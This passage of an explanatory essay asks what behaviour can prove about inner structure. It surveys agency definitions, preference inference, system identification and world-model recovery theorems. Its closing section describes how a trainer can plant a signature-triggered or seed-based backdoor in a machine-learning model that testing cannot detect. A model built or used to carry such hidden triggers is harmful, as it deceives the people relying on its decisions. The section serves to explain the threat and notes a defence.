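Block also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person would have typed. The same equipment could serve for an hour or a decade, so a longer conversation wouldn't make the machine too large, though it may be impossible to build for other reasons. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but he says so less firmly. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from the table, and says another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

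A small machine can also get its answers from someone else. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He needs almost no memory, and his brilliant play is no evidence of his intelligence. The judge therefore has to know that nobody outside the room is supplying the replies. The questions also have to be unpredictable. In what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the judge asks only questions the machine has been prepared for. This may convince an onlooker, but the judge knows how the questions were chosen and so learns nothing about the machine's general ability.

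### Would it act differently if the world did?

Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2023), look for goals in how a policy depends on the world. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal turns on the air conditioning. When the room gets cold, the thermostat keeps signalling "heat", which makes the room colder. A person operating the same equipment by hand would notice the problem and try the other button. If being an agent means adapting when your actions have different effects, the person is an agent and the thermostat alone isn't. But an engineer who had known about the wiring would have built the thermostat with the opposite rule, so the engineer and the thermostat together do adapt.

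The person's adaptation is part of their policy, because a policy specifies what to do after every history, including one in which "heat" is followed by cold. An experimenter can find it by swapping the wires and watching what the person does. The engineer's adaptation happens before the thermostat receives its first reading, and the finished thermostat's behaviour doesn't reveal it. To detect it, an experimenter has to intervene on the process that produces the policy, which for a neural network could mean training it again in an altered world.

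A chess program that reads the rules from a file and searches for good moves may have the same policy as a table of its moves. If someone edits the file so that knights move differently, the program changes its play but the table does not. This kind of adaptation therefore fails the invariance test if the interface is only the chessboard. It passes if the interface also includes the rules file, because the two systems then respond differently to an input the experimenter can vary.

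### Four choices behind the word "agent"

The thermostat's status changed when we included the engineer in the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start by dividing a definition of agency by Barandiaran and others (2009) into four conditions.

An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world they are exploring. Similarly, someone studying a learning program based on a neural network can count the whole network as part of the agent, or only its last few layers. Where the boundary is drawn can change quantities such as the best policy.

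An agent must be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. *Discovering Agents* makes this requirement precise with a diagram of causes and effects. Abel and colleagues note that whether something counts as an agent then depends on which variables the diagram contains, and two reasonable choices may give different answers.

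A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves exactly as it would if its goal were to set the room to 20 degrees. A rock's behaviour is also consistent with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a principle beyond consistency with behaviour, such as Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

An agent must adapt, adjusting its outputs to its inputs. A rule that assigns an action to each input looks adaptive because it responds to changes in the input, but it also looks fixed because it always gives the same action for the same input. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes count.

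In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose a structural condition instead. Class I systems react to the current input. Class II systems also have an internal state, which they combine with the input by a fixed rule. Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity, and only these can be agents.

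However, the line between Classes II and III depends on what counts as the state. Suppose a machine has a state s and a set of weights w that determine how it responds, and its activity changes both. If the state is s alone, the rule that updates it changes, and the machine belongs to Class III. If the state is the pair (s, w), a single fixed rule updates the pair, and the machine belongs to Class II. A neuroscientist may have good reasons to separate slowly changing connections from quickly changing activity, but doing so is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind.

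A property can depend on a frame without being subjective. Speed depends on a frame, for example, but observers who agree on the frame measure the same speed. Abel and colleagues describe the choices involved as arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are possible, not that all are equally good. The paper leaves open how to choose between them, and it contains no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof.

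Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to derive one part of the frame, the boundary, from the physics of simple simulated universes. He looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms fit this condition, since half an organism is far rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also fit it, and Biehl does not define the pursuit of goals.

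### One policy, many goals

Even if everyone agrees that a system is an agent, its behaviour may not show what it wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring a person's reward function, a numerical description of their preferences, from their actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what this requires when people make mistakes.

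They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose a person presses the button of the one-button lamp whenever it is dark and leaves it alone whenever it is lit. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

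| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for the other |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for the other |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

In the first row the person likes what they do, in the second they always do what they like least, and in the third they press out of habit and don't care. The same construction works for any policy, and every reward function is compatible with every policy because the indifferent planner ignores the reward function it is given. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the whole policy.

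The ambiguity matters for a machine meant to help the person. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives that policy at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward function.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. A program that contains a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so

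K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

A program that contains the policy can also produce the indifferent pair in a few lines, so

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these inequalities mean that no compatible pair is much simpler than the indifferent pair or either of the other two pairs in the table. The pair that most people would consider correct is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain this information. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish this pair from its opposite. If (p, R) is this pair, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner undo the reversal gives a pair with the same policy, the reward function −R and nearly the same length.

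Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because lengths depend on the programming language. A language could make the intended pair arbitrarily short, for instance by writing it as the single symbol "0", but the language's designer would already have to know which pair was intended.

To get an answer, the observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward function that the behaviour doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability that they choose an action grows exponentially with its value. This assumption excludes two of the three readings of the lamp. A person with no preferences would press at random, and a person who preferred darkness would usually leave a dark lamp alone. If the observer sees enough different situations, the reward function is then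 determined up to changes that make no difference, such as doubling every reward.

However, the method misreads any systematic mistake as a preference. If a person keeps putting off a medical appointment that they want to have, the method assigns them a preference for not going. Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred the bias together with the preferences. Another source of assumptions is that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

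The grid-world experiment also relies on such an assumption. It attributes to the triangle the goal of reaching the magenta balloon because its list of possible goals includes reaching balloons but not avoiding them. Its formula allows an error rate of 100%, at which an agent never takes the best move. If the list also included avoiding each balloon, and the triangle had only two moves at each step, the same path would fit equally well with an agent that wants to reach the magenta balloon and never errs or one that wants to avoid it and always errs.

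### Which uses of "agent" need inner structure

A Go player who says that AlphaGo wants to win is usually predicting its next moves. This use passes the invariance test, because the prediction is equally accurate for any system that makes the same moves. Scoring a system also passes the test, whether the score is a Go rating, the Legg–Hutter measure or the value of a policy in a warehouse.

Attributing a particular goal fails the test, because the three people at the lamp have the same policy but want different things. If we fix a planner in advance, behaviour determines the goal again, but we have then moved the claim about inner structure into the choice of planner, much as the designer of the diamond vault moved it into the utility function.

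Predicting what a system will do outside the tested range also fails if the only experiments allowed are those already run. Suppose the triangle has gone straight to the magenta balloon in every trial, and the balloon has always been in the same corner. A triangle that does this might be heading for the balloon, heading for the corner, or replaying a stored route. If the experimenter moves the balloon, the triangle heading for the balloon will follow it, and the other two will go to the empty corner. Until then, the intentional stance predicts all three equally well, and their records don't show which one will follow the balloon. To find out in advance, the experimenter has to look inside or use a theorem to infer inner structure, such as a world model, from good performance on enough different tasks.

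## What can behaviour prove about inner structure?

In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine, because whatever inputs the experimenter tries, some other machine would give the same outputs and then behave differently.

Suppose a lamp works normally for 999 presses and then stays lit. A customer who stops after 999 presses can't tell it from the one-bit machine A.

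Moore also showed that identification is possible if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. The sticking lamp has to count its presses, so it needs 1,000 states. If a lamp has at most n states and matches machine A for n presses, it will match forever. To see why, we can list the states of both lamps together, at most n + 2 in all, and group them by what they show now. We then split the groups by what they show after one press, after two, and so on. Once a further press splits no group, no later press will split one either. We start with two groups, lit and dark, and can't end with more than n + 2, so every split happens within n presses. The sticking lamp, with n = 1,000, shows its fault on press 1,000, the last press at which a split is possible.

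The number of presses needed soon becomes impractical. Five bytes of memory allow about 10^12 states, and a customer pressing once a second would need about 35,000 years. With several inputs, even a small machine can be hard to identify. A lock with keys for the digits 0 to 9 and a 12-digit code needs only 13 states, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try 10^12 combinations.

Even a complete identification reveals only the behaviour. Machine B, which counts from 0 to 3, also matches machine A forever.

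### A hidden variable that grows

In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman showed how much a system can hide from its inputs and outputs. A simple example has an input u, two inner variables x and z, and the equations

dx/dt = x, dz/dt = −z + u, output = z.

If x starts at 0.001, it grows as 0.001 · e^t and reaches about 22 at t = 10. The output includes only z, which doesn't depend on x, so no experiment through the interface can reveal the growth. Control engineers call x an *unobservable mode*. A system without x has the same behaviour. Kalman proved that the input-output behaviour of a linear system determines only the part of the system that inputs can influence and outputs can reveal.

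Now suppose x is the temperature of a component, in degrees above normal, and the component melts at 22. The output shows no sign of the fault before t = 10. After that, the equations no longer describe the machine, and the fault may become visible. The property "every inner variable stays within safe limits" therefore fails the invariance test, so an engineer has to check it from the equations.

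Behaviour alone can prove a statement about inner structure only if the statement is true of every realization of that behaviour. Every realization of the lamp's behaviour has at least two states, but some keep a log, so the behaviour cannot prove that the lamp keeps no log. An extra fact, such as a limit on the number of states, rules out some realizations, so more statements may be true of all those that remain.

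### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant asked this question in 2019. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might contain a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He also warned that the question was not yet well specified. Someone could make the answer trivially yes by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

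A lookup table could behave like an agent without having an agent-like architecture, but Garrabrant didn't count it as a direct counterexample because filling in the table might require an agent, such as Block's team of programmers. Garrabrant's longer conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. On this reading, a digger wasp that always responds to a stimulus in the same way may owe its competence to a search by evolution.

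This makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for predicting what a finished system will do, because the wasp, like the rewired thermostat, may not adapt to a new situation.

In 2022, John Wentworth treated the question as a problem about selection. He asked whether most systems that reliably steer distant parts of the world towards particular outcomes contain search and a world model. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes two filters, one that keeps policies that perform well across many environments and one that removes policies with long descriptions.

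The second filter is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table with an action for every possible sequence of 100 binary observations has 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. If a planner for the same task takes a million bits, a limit of a billion bits admits the planner and excludes the table. Shieber used the size of the universe as the limit in a similar argument about conversations. A short program could still generate the table's rows by running a planner, but that program would contain the planner.

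The filters don't yet amount to a theorem, because nobody has defined the structure that the remaining policies are supposed to share. A definition would have to allow for degrees, since a program may plan in some situations and follow fixed rules in others. And if a few rules of thumb are enough to do well in all the chosen environments, a short program can pass both filters without planning.

### Recovering a world model from choices

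In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) look only for a model of the environment, not a complete agent-like architecture. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The model estimates every transition probability, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

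The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent receives the current state and a goal as inputs, can eventually get from any state to any other, and never randomizes. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

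Suppose a warehouse robot that tries to drive up a ramp reaches the top with probability P = 0.3. An experimenter who knows only the robot's policy can find P by giving it either-or goals:

- flash a green light, then try the ramp ten times and reach the top at most k times; or
- flash a red light, then try the ramp ten times and reach the top more than k times.

The robot can always return to the foot of the ramp and can't change the odds of an attempt, so its only useful decision is which light to flash.

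| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | green |

The experimenter finds the first k for which the robot chooses green, subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts. Here the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 1,000 attempts, the best robot would switch at k = 300, and the estimate would be 0.2995.

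A robot that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late. If δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives estimates of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

For N attempts, the number of successes has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). The permitted failure rate requires that the chance of at least as many successes as the switch point, and the chance of at most as many, are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the switch point then lies within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean. Dividing by N gives the error in P. Each attempt needs two sub-goals, one for reaching the ramp and one for the result, and the light adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. The error is therefore at most

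√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.0075 at depth 10,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) reveals P to within about 0.022 at depth 10,000.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error at depth 100 is 0.0047, almost five times P. If the rare event is a forklift tipping over, the robot can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that forklifts can tip over.

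Richens and colleagues also tested the approach in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used a simpler algorithm with weaker guarantees to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Maximum goal depth | Average error after 500 training steps | Average error after 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
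| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the estimates from the better-trained agents were still close on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the training steps. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model without direct access to it, but doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model would acquire one.

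### Agents with few goals

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that it may not be possible to work out any transition probability from the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one. For each set of possible next states, the policy shows only which action is most likely to lead to a state in that set. The same policy would also be perfect in an environment where all actions have the same effect, whatever its transition probabilities are.

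An agent may also pursue a single goal over a long time. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance. Learning which policy earns the most reward gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward function that gives at least two states different rewards.

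With n states and m actions, there are m^n policies that choose an action from the current state. Swapping the effects of two actions in some states turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of m^n.

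With the experiment's 20 states and 5 actions, a policy for one goal contains about 46 bits, while a complete description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent with one goal can therefore perform perfectly while its policy reveals very little about the world.

The policy provides the 46 bits only if we know it is optimal. The same policy chosen at random would reveal nothing about the environment. The recovery theorem also requires knowing that the agent is competent. Its algorithm would produce estimates for an incompetent agent too, but they might have nothing to do with the real environment.

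### Agents that randomize or make mistakes

Few real agents perform well on every goal in a large class. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the either-or goals and lets the agent randomize. It measures performance by *regret*, the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible one.

In an either-or goal, the better option succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent chooses the worse option with probability w, its regret is

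w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For options that succeed 80% and 20% of the time, m = 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so a regret of 0.075 means the agent chooses wrongly one time in ten. Low regret is weak evidence that the agent chooses correctly between nearly equal options, because a wrong choice there adds almost no regret.

Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all k, instead of looking for a single switch point. The bound on the average error of the resulting estimates has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of attempts in the goals grows, but the other is always at least as large as the average regret. So in Nayebi's guarantee, unlike in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, deeper goals can't compensate for a constant failure rate. The difference arises because Nayebi allows an agent to fail badly at some of the goals.

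Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement for every goal but lets the agent randomize. The failure rate must then be below ½, because an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices contain no information about P.

For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes uses simpler goals that each need only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The either-or goal for 50 attempts has to list every order in which successes and failures can occur, about 10^15 sequences. If the robot prefers three failures to one success, then P ≤ (1 − P)^3. If it prefers one success to four failures, then P ≥ (1 − P)^4. These two choices alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

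With such goals, the error shrinks as log n / n, where n measures the depth, even if the agent has a fixed failure rate below ½. The general bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks only as 1/√n. The improvement applies to imperfect agents, since the original either-or goals already give an error of order 1/n if the agent is optimal. The new goals work better for imperfect agents because the chance of a run falls quickly with its length, so a small failure rate can account for only a small difference in length.

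However, long runs are extremely unlikely. To narrow P = 0.3 down to a range of about 0.0005, the robot has to compare around 300 successes in a row with 1,000 failures in a row, and each has a probability of about 10^−155. The theorem assumes that the robot still chooses well, but nobody could check this by counting how often it succeeds. With the original either-or goals, by contrast, the best agent always has at least an even chance of success.

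### Agents that can't see the state

If the agent receives only observations, the results depend on whether its goals refer to observations or to hidden states.

Cifuentes keeps the goals defined in terms of hidden states. The recovery theorem then still holds with an error of order 1/√n, even if every state produces the same observation. In that case the agent can't tell where it is or whether it has succeeded, but after its first action it can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to know which option is more likely to succeed.

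The theorem doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from. In the vault example, the agent couldn't learn from the green and red lights which colour meant that the diamond was inside. An agent that reliably succeeds at goals about the diamond must have this information from somewhere else, such as its designers. Cifuentes points out that recovery can fail if the goals refer to observations. When every state looks the same, all policies do equally well at such goals, so the transition probabilities can't be inferred from even an optimal policy.

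Nayebi instead uses goals about observations and recovers predictions of observations. The agent bets on whether a test will succeed. A test succeeds if certain observations follow certain actions, as in predictive representations of state. If a test succeeds with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the best agent bets on success in both, so simple bets are not enough to recover the probabilities. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bet on every test is the same.

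We can estimate a test's probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the test has probability 0.72 and ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The best agent prefers the test to the first seven of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05.

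These bets can also show that an agent remembers a difference between past observations. Suppose a screen briefly shows red or green and then goes blank. A bell later rings with probability 0.8 after red and 0.2 after green. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases when it bets, it must bet on the bell with the same probability q. Its regret is 0.75(1 − q) after red and 0.75q after green, so the average is 0.375 whatever q is. An agent with a lower average regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes red from green.

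### What would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't generally determine these counterfactuals.

For example, suppose a machine has a left and a right button, and each lights a lamp with probability ½. Before each press, a hidden coin lands heads or tails and determines which buttons work. In the first version of the machine, both buttons work after heads and neither works after tails. In the second, only the left button works after heads and only the right one works after tails. If someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first version, but not in the second.

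Both versions have the same transition probabilities, so the same policies are optimal for every goal in both. No algorithm that sees only an agent's policy can determine which version the agent was trained on, and the agent couldn't have learned this by pressing buttons either. An observer would have to examine the mechanism to tell the versions apart. This problem doesn't arise if each action in each state always has the same result.

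Transition probabilities can also fail to show what causes what within a single step. If a fan's speed and the room temperature change together, the probabilities may not reveal which affects the other. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can handle new goals without knowing this, but may need to know it to handle changes in the environment.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine summarizes, covers agents that adapt to such changes. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one can work. An experimenter sets the variable so that the first treatment can work in a fraction α of cases, and tells the agent this fraction. If the best choice switches to the first treatment at α = 0.25, then that treatment must be three times as effective in its cases as the second is in the others. The experimenter can combine many such switch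 points to recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility.

### Determining, storing and using a model

Each recovery theorem starts from the agent's performance and reaches a conclusion about what its policy determines.

| Result | What the agent does well | What its policy determines |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | every goal up to a given depth, without randomizing | transition probabilities |
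| Cifuentes, two-sequence goals | every goal with two sequences, without randomizing | transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes, hidden states | every goal about the true states | transition probabilities |
| Nayebi, visible states | either-or goals, on average | transition probabilities, on average |
| Nayebi, lotteries | bets about observations, on average | predictions of observations |
| Harwood and colleagues | one reward function, perfectly | n log m bits about the environment |

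All these conclusions pass the invariance test. If a lookup table has the same policy as a planner, the algorithms recover the same model from both. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent.

Nayebi's memory theorem does establish something about what the agent stores. Its conclusion passes the invariance test, because any realization that performs well must be in different states after red and after green. The theorem doesn't show how those states differ, since the agent could perform well by storing either a single bit or a complete log.

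Nayebi also draws conclusions about "informational modularity" when the tests fall into separate groups, and about lasting inner variables that resemble some functions of emotion when conditions change. The proofs again show which situations the memory must distinguish, but they don't show that separate parts of the agent store these distinctions. An agent that mixes them all in one large number would also satisfy the theorems.

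Whether a lookup table stores a world model depends partly on what "store" means. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. With 50 values of k for each, the experimenter needs 100,000 first actions to estimate all the probabilities. In order of increasing k, the best answers for one transition are "red" up to some point and "green" after it, and the position of the change gives the probability. A table of these answers therefore contains a world model, though in an inconvenient notation.

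But the table may not use it as a model. If someone changes the entries for the ramp so that the probability of reaching the top appears to be 0.6, the table's answers for every other goal that involves the ramp stay the same. If a planner used one stored number for that probability, changing the number would change all those answers, as with the chess program that reads its rules from a file. To find out whether an agent uses a model, an experimenter has to alter the part that seems to contain it and check whether the agent's choices change accordingly.

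Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inner structure of neural networks by changing their activations. They first train a second program, called a *probe*, to read a feature such as the position of a chess piece from the activations. Richens and colleagues note that the information recovered this way may be partly in the probe. They also warn that assuming an agent will respond consistently to such changes almost amounts to assuming that it has a causal model.

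### Reading behaviour off the code

Access to the code doesn't remove all these difficulties. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others don't, no general procedure can decide from the code which programs have it. The theorem covers exactly the properties that pass the invariance test. Other properties, such as the number of lines in a program, may be easy to read off.

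For any program M, we can build a lamp that works normally but runs M one step further at each press of its switch. Once M halts, the lamp stays dark forever, so the lamp goes wrong if and only if M halts. A procedure that could determine, for every lamp, whether it will ever go wrong would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular lamp. Machine A has two states, and tracing both takes a moment. A lamp with a 300-bit counter has about 10^90 states, too many for any computer to trace. But if it lights exactly when the last bit is 1, a one-line proof shows that it switches between on and off at every step, because adding 1 always flips the last bit, even when the counter returns to zero. This proof would not work for a different 300-bit lamp that went dark after one particular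 count.

Someone can also hide a fault deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The company can make the program check for a digital signature hidden in small details of an application, and reverse its normal decision if the signature is valid. Anyone with the secret key can then trigger the reversal by slightly changing an application.

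The bank can run as many test applications as it likes, but finding one that triggers the backdoor would amount to forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient series of queries can distinguish the altered program from the original. Some applications do lead to different decisions, so the two programs are behaviourally equivalent only if the permitted experiments are limited to those a bank could carry out in a reasonable time. Testing has the same limitation with the 12-digit lock.

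An analyst who reads the program may find the code that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore construct a second kind of backdoor for certain simple learning methods that use random features. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers it starts from. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, even someone with the full trained model and the training data can't efficiently tell this model from an honestly trained one. The bank could protect itself by requiring the company to take its random numbers from a public source and then repeating the training to check the result.
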